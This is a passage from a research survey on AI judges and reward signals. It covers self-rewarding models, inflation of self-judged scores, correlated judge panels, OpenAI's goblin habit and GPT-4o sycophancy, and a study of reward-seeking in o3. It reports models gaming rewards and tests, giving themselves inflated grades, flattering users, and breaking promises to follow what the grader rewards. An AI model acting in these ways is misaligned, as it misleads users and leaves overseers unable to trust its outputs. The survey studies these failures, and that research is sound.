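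Pathmanathan and Huang tested this on two sets of preferences about harmful answers. On the first, REFORM added about 4,250 pairs to the original 42,537. The retrained models generally handled padding, repetition and misspelling better, but in one case handled capital letters slightly worse. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one data set and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, a loss of about three and nine pairs respectively out of the 512 test pairs in each.

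REFORM's labels are its weak point, because it assumes that a well-behaved policy still writes a good answer when the search pushes it towards low-scoring words. If the answer is actually bad, the "correction" teaches the reward model a new mistake. The researchers suggest having people label the generated pairs, which would bring back some of the cost that AI feedback was supposed to save.

### What each method requires

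| Method | Needs in advance | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bias (CHERRL) | A known bias and a judge that detects it | Natural biases that nobody thought to plant |
| Log-reading agent | Answers and rewards saved throughout training | Shortcuts with no visible pattern in the text |
| Two-judge tracking | A stronger judge and separate test prompts | Errors that both judges share, and faults in the rubric |
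| Rubric dropout | Rubrics with enough separate criteria | Shortcuts that satisfy most criteria at once |
| Stress tests | Edits that leave the content unchanged | Weaknesses that none of the edits touch |
| REFORM | Labelled pairs, two policies and a reward model that can score unfinished answers | Errors outside the search, and the reasons for those it finds |

Saved logs cost the least of these requirements, but a team cannot recreate them after the run. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent analyzed a run for about five cents. The two-judge method can also work after the run if the team has kept its checkpoints, since the reference judge can mark answers from each one. A team that keeps only the final model can still discover that the model cheats, but not when it started cheating.

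## Models that judge their own answers: errors over repeated rounds

In most of the training runs described so far, the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. A developer can instead have the policy judge its own answers. This removes the need to build and host a second model, and the judge may improve along with the policy. But whatever causes the model to make a mistake in an answer may also cause it to misjudge that answer, and the next round of training then uses that grade.

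### Three rounds of self-rewarding

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential paper from Meta, reports three rounds of training on Llama 2 70B. The first round was supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples chosen to agree with human rankings. Only the last two rounds used the model's own judgments.

In the second round, a separate model wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer from 0 to 5, using the average of three grades. The highest- and lowest-graded answers became a training pair for DPO. The third round repeated this, with the updated policy writing and grading the answers.

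| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, according to GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School science (ARC) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

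The judge improved, but mostly because of human data. A model without the grading examples agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Those examples added 13.6 percentage points, and the two self-judged rounds added another 3.0.

The main evaluation also relied on an AI judge, GPT-4. The answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced GPT-4's judgments. When they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, they also preferred answers from the later rounds. But scores on the last three tests in the table, which have answer keys, fell slightly each round. The researchers describe performance on such tests as roughly maintained and note that their training prompts had little to do with the tests. Training also relied on judgments from another company's model, Claude 2, which compared checkpoints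 to decide when each DPO run should stop.

This design trains the model on its answers and never rewards it for giving high grades. Africa and Ting (2025) removed that safeguard in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Their models wrote an answer and then a grade, which served as the reward. On summaries, Llama 3.1 8B soon gave itself about 0.95, while it scored about 0.05 on the quality measure. That measure counts words shared with a reference summary, so even a good summary scores well below 1. A fairer comparison is a model that also graded itself but was rewarded according to the outside measure. Its grades exceeded the measure by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward.

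### A check the judge never sees

Zhou tested self-judging on GSM8K, where a program can compare each final answer with the known one. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to this comparison, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor.

Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions per round and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds and tested the models on 1,319 other questions. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

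At the start, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. The difference between these rates, J, was 0.31, which should have been enough for slow improvement if the judge's errors had been random. But four in five answers were wrong, so about 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong too. Many training pairs must have paired a convincing wrong answer with an unconvincing one, which teaches a model only to be convincing. J had fallen to 0.06 by the end.

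Two further experiments help locate the cause. Zhou had the original, untrained judge mark wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more persuasive, whether or not training had also made the judge more lenient. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of those the judge accepted, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by three points. The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes, and they were shorter on average than those that had fooled it before.

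The size of the effect depends on Zhou's deliberate choice to keep accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning mode and asking for a brief structured answer. With reasoning on, the models started at 76–88% accuracy, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. Chance also affected the results. When Gemma 3 12B judged its own answers, its acceptance rate rose from 65% to 81–86% in three of five runs but did not rise in the other two.

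Zhou explains the role of accuracy by noting that the gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. This bound is true by arithmetic, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is more useful to measure how close each model comes to the bound.

| Model and task after self-training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
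| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, similar problems, with reasoning | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 11 points | −4 points | – |

The gap can be small even when the judge misses most mistakes. With reasoning on, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers.

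### How much independence a panel has

After training, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges unanimously accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three runs. The lowest rate was 55%.

If three judges each accepted 72% of wrong answers and their errors were independent, all three would accept about 37% of them (0.72³). Correlation would account for any excess over that rate. Zhou measured the 72% rate for a single Qwen judge with a stricter prompt on the 128-question sample, so the panel's own rates on the full test give a better comparison.

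| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma | All three, if independent | All three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 48% | 76% | 24% | 44% |
| After training | 91% | 57% | 92% | 47% | 55% |

Before training, correlation between the judges' errors nearly doubled the panel's error rate. After training, it added only eight percentage points, mainly because two of the judges accepted almost everything by then. A panel that must be unanimous can accept no more wrong answers than its strictest member, Llama, which accepted 57%. The other two accepted 97% of the wrong answers that Llama accepted, so adding them caught very few more errors. On programming problems, where the judges were stricter, a different panel of three accepted 16% of wrong programs, compared with the 7% expected if their errors had been independent.

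Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it unanimously accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that played no part in training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses a formula that turns correlation into a number of independent judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

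independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives the figure of 2.18 cited earlier. Zhou's three judges had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 on wrong answers, which makes them worth about 1.7 to 1.9. As k grows, the value approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6 for the nine-judge panel, so hiring dozens more judges of the same kind would add less than half a vote. The nine judges' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

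### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge can favour a policy's answers even when the two are different models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those large models judge the small models' answers.

The preference leakage score measures how much a judge favours the student that learned from it. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% with another judge, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this excess across two student-teacher pairs.

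| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same company, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same company, more distant versions | 2.8% |

The second row involves two generations of students, and most of the favouritism remained after the extra step. It was strongest on subjective questions and weakest on those with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems.

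A judge can reward a familiar style without identifying its source. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their students, but a small text classifier could tell with 82% accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

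The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. This may mean that neither judge was biased, or that both favored the same features, because a score based on differences between two judges cannot detect a bias they share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a reason to suspect that models from different companies share biases. Judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

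Both studies measured favouritism in evaluation rather than in training rewards. In training, the same favouritism would reward a policy for resembling its judge, although the effect may depend on the learning method. The leakage score was only 5.2% when the teachers supplied preference labels for DPO instead of example answers.

### Making the judge answer first

According to Zhou, the verdicts are inflated because a judge shown an answer rates how plausible it looks instead of working out whether it is right. The stricter prompt mentioned above told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

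To fix this, the researchers required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. On the same 128-question sample, this cut the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer under both prompts, so seeing it does not by itself explain the errors. But the new procedure also replaced the judge's free choice of score with an exact match, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from answering first.

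Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. Zhou then used this version as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds, but the policy's accuracy barely changed.

This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that judges accepted empty answers because they solved the question themselves. Those judges could match their own solution to a reference answer, whereas Zhou's procedure requires a comparison with the policy's answer.

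A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B with reasoning solved 93% of them, so its ceiling is 7%. For a judge that solves 30%, the ceiling is 70%, which gives little protection. If the judge and the policy are the same model, they may well share mistakes and come close to that ceiling.

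In Zhou's programming test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each task, and a judge selected the one it rated best. When the same model was the judge, its acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 59 percentage points. Having it answer the task itself before judging increased the gap to 64 points. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, answering first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

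The remedy also needs answers that a program can match, and two good essays or two sensible pieces of advice on the same subject will not be identical. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before reading the answer, but has not tried this. The judge would still have to decide whether the answer meets the rubric, and many of the errors in earlier sections arose at that step.

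### What happens over more rounds

When Zhou extended self-training to five rounds, the judge's acceptance rate levelled off at about 90% and accuracy stayed flat. The errors may have stopped growing because the judge was already accepting nearly every answer.

Self-judging can work much better than this at first. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, but let it write out full solutions. The reward was the log-probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers. Some of this gain may have come from the model learning to put the final answer where the checking program looked for it.

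With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer on 1% of training prompts largely prevented it. This result is promising for developers who can obtain a few reliable labels, though it comes from one task and one small model.

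Other methods drop the written verdict and reward the model for agreeing with itself. The model answers a question several times, and the most common answer is rewarded. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this worked as well as training on true answers at first, but later failed. They tuned five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable setting lasted only about 1,000 steps.

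*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a model at that point. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Its attempts at each question all agreed, so they all earned the full reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the collapse in accuracy coincided with a sudden jump in self-assigned reward. A developer could watch for that jump without knowing any correct answers.

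In He and colleagues' experiments, runs with 128 or fewer training problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. In one run, the model's most common answer was wrong on nearly all 32 training problems, yet its scores on other tests still improved.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a race between two processes. Training makes the model more certain of its favourite answer to each problem, but with N problems, each gets only 1/N of the updates. Meanwhile, every problem updates the parameters they share, which can push all the answers in the same direction, for example towards 0. The speed of that shared drift does not depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives it more time to take over before the individual answers settle. The estimated number of problems at which collapse begins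 is

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the random push that starts the drift, λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs were right no more often than a forecast that every run would collapse.

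Errors can also shrink as training continues. He and colleagues had a model check its own solutions to a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check, combining given numbers to reach a target. The accuracy of its rewards fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, then recovered while real performance kept rising. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), training the judge alongside the policy reduced reward hacking, but progress levelled off, apparently at the limit of what the judge could verify. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a judge of images and text that improved over four rounds of training on its own data, by 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later round.

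Small changes between rounds may be measurement noise. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem. The unchanged model appeared to forget nine problems and learn six. With 128 answers per problem, it appeared to forget one and learn none. Using this more reliable method, they found that the model forgot between 88 and 106 of 1,163 problems after three rounds of self-training, compared with 8 apparent losses for an untrained model. They chose mostly problems that the model could solve only sometimes, so the loss on an ordinary test would probably be smaller.

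## OpenAI's goblin habit: a reward whose effects spread

In self-training, a model is trained on its own answers. Commercial models can also be trained on answers from earlier generations, and can pick up habits that a reward encouraged in those generations. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the models behind ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors because of a reward for one optional personality. By the time the company found the cause, the habit had spread to answers that the reward never scored and to a newer model that never offered the personality.

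### Tracing a word to a reward

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The complaints led staff to check for verbal tics, but did not identify a cause or mention creatures. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check.

The counts showed that the researcher's examples were more than coincidence. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, and the increase did not look especially alarming at the time. The counts could not show whether the model had changed or users had started asking about different things.

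A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and staff looked at which conversations the words came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and creatures were especially common for people who had chosen "Nerdy". Its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, asked for a playful mentor who would avoid "the trap of self-seriousness". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that is

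(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times the rate in all other responses.

This ruled out a general fashion for goblins on the internet as the cause, because that would have affected the personalities more evenly. The request for playfulness might still have been enough to make the model mention creatures, people who chose Nerdy might have asked more questions about fantasy games, or training might have rewarded creature words.

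Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited data sets. A difference in subject matter could not explain this, since the tasks were the same.

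The comparison does not isolate the effect of the creature words. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. A stricter test would replace each creature with a plain metaphor and score the answer again, much as Su reformatted answers to see whether style affected GPT-4o's verdicts. OpenAI does not report such a test, the number of data sets, or the size of the difference in scores. Whether the reward favours the words or the playfulness, training makes goblins more common if they usually appear in high-scoring answers.

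Finally, staff tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The prompt could not be the whole cause, because the words also became more common in answers written without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. The similar increases are good evidence for this but not proof, because some other part of training might have caused both. A second run without the Nerdy reward would be more convincing, but the company does not describe one.

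### Did an AI judge score the style?

OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal" and does not say how it computed the scores. An AI judge probably produced them, because a program cannot easily check whether an answer is playful, and reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could read. A prompted judge or a reward model could have treated mentions of goblins as a sign of playfulness, as the reward model in Constitutional AI seems to have scored comforting phrases highly wherever they appeared.

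On this reading, the judge could have been right about every individual answer, since a goblin metaphor may well make one nerdy answer better. The problem appears only across thousands of answers, as it did with the repeated opening line in the story experiments.

### How ordinary answers picked up the habit

The Nerdy reward scored only answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But the model uses the same weights under every prompt, so the goblin habit could spread to other answers.

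The equal relative growth is what one would expect if training had changed something that all the contexts share, although OpenAI does not test this explanation. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 4% to 12% for Nerdy answers and from 0.05% to 0.15% for ordinary ones. Both rates tripled, although the first rose by eight percentage points and the second by only a tenth of one. A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. If training adds 1.1 to a rare word's score in every context, the word's probability roughly triples in every context, because e^1.1 is about 3.

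ChatGPT's ordinary responses very rarely mentioned goblins, but there were 39 of them for every Nerdy one, so they still accounted for a third of the goblin mentions.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the spread of such habits directly. They fine-tuned 120 models from Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, each to show one of four behaviours, such as including the word "Goblin" in every answer. They trained each model under one of 15 system prompts, then tested it under the others.

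How far a behaviour spread depended on the training prompt. A goblin habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" turned up almost everywhere, while some other prompts kept it largely confined. The researchers suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its answers in every context. On this account, training under a prompt that produces something close to this persona changes what all contexts share, while training under a more distant prompt has a more local effect. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state, before any fine-tuning. The further a prompt moved them, the less the behaviour spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

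By this theory alone, a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should have kept the goblins fairly well confined to answers given under it. In the same experiments, goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under a "Playful" prompt than under others. But earlier training can weaken this separation. When the researchers first trained a model to answer under the Playful prompt as it would by default, the difference fell to 51.3 points for goblins, and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily). OpenAI's models go through many stages of training, any of which might have had a similar effect. The comparison is loose, though, because the small models learned by imitating data in which every answer contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning.

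The persona study also tested a remedy, which penalises the model if its behaviour under a reference persona changes while it learns under another prompt. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. OpenAI could in principle have used a similar penalty to confine the Nerdy style to the Nerdy personality, but nobody has reported trying it on a commercial model.

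A rewarded style can also spread within a single task and break it. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a policy that learned to write software tools. At training steps 3 to 5, code divided into helper functions tended to earn more reward because it worked better. At step 6, the policy wrote elaborate helpers, but none of its functions had the name required by the tool's description, so the tool failed. The problem barely showed in the reward curve but was visible in a separate count of mismatched names, so the paper recommends tracking such counts throughout training.

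### Why the next model still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins in that model's traffic dropped. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone knew the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Staff searched its supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

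Those examples suggest how the habit survived. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contained creatures. The model then wrote about creatures more often, and some of its answers went into the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every word of that data, so the habit could continue without the reward. As with the inverted scores in UltraFeedback, the fault had moved from the scoring into the data, and correcting the scoring could not remove it.

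OpenAI does not say how much each cause contributed. GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning may also have used the Nerdy reward before the company removed it, so the reused answers might explain only part of the increase. Training two versions of the model on data that differs only in whether it includes the creature examples would separate the two causes.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they started testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Retraining a finished model is slow and expensive, so the company added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt. The instruction, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. This suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights.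 OpenAI also published a command that users can run to delete the instruction if they want the creature references back.

Filtering works only on words that somebody has thought to look for. The first complaints were about overfamiliarity, which has no keyword. If the Nerdy reward also encouraged an overfamiliar tone, sentences in that tone could have entered the fine-tuning data in the same way, and a search for "goblin" would have missed most of them.

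### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt much faster with a more serious change in a model's behaviour. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

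OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's initial statement, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals with different weights. These measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written specification, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

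Changes that pass individually can fail in combination. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. Each new signal gets 20% of the total weight, and the main signal gets the rest.

| Signals in use | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.20 |
| Main signal and one new signal | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.08 |
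| Main signal and both new signals | 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04 |

When a developer tests either new signal alone, the candid answer scores higher. When both are added, training favours the flattering answer, even though each signal still gives the two answers the same scores. OpenAI's actual case was more complicated because it also involved memory and newer data, which are not reward signals, and OpenAI has not published the weights it gave the signals.

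The new signal came from users' clicks, so the problem was not simply a bad AI judge. But no users had clicked on the answers the model wrote during training, so some system had to predict what users would think of them. That system was probably a reward model trained on the clicks, though OpenAI does not say so.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were mainly concerned about tone and style. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the expert testers' impressions and launched the model.

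The A/B test was a weak check for this fault. According to OpenAI, such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether its answers have become better or only more flattering. The same circularity arises when the final evaluator comes from the same family as the training judge.

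OpenAI could undo the sycophancy in a day because the fault was confined to one update and the previous version still existed. The goblin habit built up over several releases, and going back to a model without it would have lost months of other improvements. After rolling back the sycophantic update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions. Tests for a specific fault help when somebody can name the fault in advance, and nobody could have named the goblin habit.

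### A broader habit: siding with the grader

Training might also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and to do that, whatever the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is harder to detect than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count. A reward-seeking model behaves exactly as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish it from a model that isn't seeking reward. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which a model can learn as a narrow trick without any notion of a grader.

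The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models the public used. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a late version that was asked for a random odd number, although a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

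Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to measure reward-seeking. In tests for it, two of the o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt also works poorly, because a capable model may recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, training manuals and company memos, and fine-tuned o3 on them. Some described an automated OpenAI grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. Others reported that users prefer ordinary loops. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them.

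Each set of documents had to put two parties in conflict. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and used them. A model that learns what a grader rewards could likewise assume that users want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model with the preferences reversed and compared them:

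gap = rate of the feature when the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it − rate when the grader opposes it and the other party prefers it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. They repeated this for three coding-style features and every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law), which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each saved version.

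The researchers first tried the method on versions of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to please one known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions, whichever party opposed it. When neither party was the grader, their preference between the two changed little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two other tests that the researchers examined closely.

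The promise test also measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it could not finish the job without the tool. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finished tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other set taught the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
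|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it trained on the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty, however, nearly stopped it from breaking promises, even though its own developers supposedly wanted the task finished. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

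Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing software tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. On list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the model based on GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

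The evidence bears on AI judges only indirectly, because the documents described an automated code grader and the study does not identify which rewards in o3's training caused the change. Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader increases reward in almost any environment, so the strategy could become more common under accurate rewards as well as faulty ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, the kind of analysis needed to determine which rewards caused the change.

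The o3 result also comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on fake documents may also change more than the intended belief. In December 2026, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in an attempted replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Either Olmo's training did not produce the habit, or fine-tuning on the documents did not instill the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues had warned that these possibilities are hard to tell apart on a new model, because they had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable.

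## DeepSeek's choices: the engineering cost of a second model

The surest way to avoid an AI judge's errors is to train without one. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, did this with R1-Zero in January 2025 but has used AI judges in later models. Its reports and other teams' measurements of running costs help explain both decisions.

### R1-Zero: rules only

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model. One program compared answers with known solutions or ran code against tests, and another checked that the model had put its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

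DeepSeek said it did not use neural reward models on these tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training, retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing power, and they complicate the pipeline.

The size of the run makes the first reason more persuasive. R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. A trick that appeared once in 100,000 answers would appear about 53 times, and a judge that mistakenly scored it highly would reinforce it each time.

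Leaving out the judge was also fairly easy, because a program could check the answers to the tasks. But the resulting model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

### R1: 400 steps of preference rewards

DeepSeek built the second model, R1, to fix these problems. Its training alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. Rules still scored the reasoning tasks. Reward models scored general prompts, but only in the final 400 steps.

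DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, labelled the training data for the helpfulness reward model by comparing each pair of answers four times, with the order chosen at random. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. This left 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe.

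DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. The paper illustrates this with a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. That drop is a good reason to stop early, but it is weaker evidence that the policy had fooled the reward model, because the answers might have become more helpful while training made the policy worse at programming. Human ratings of helpfulness from different points in the run would distinguish the two explanations.

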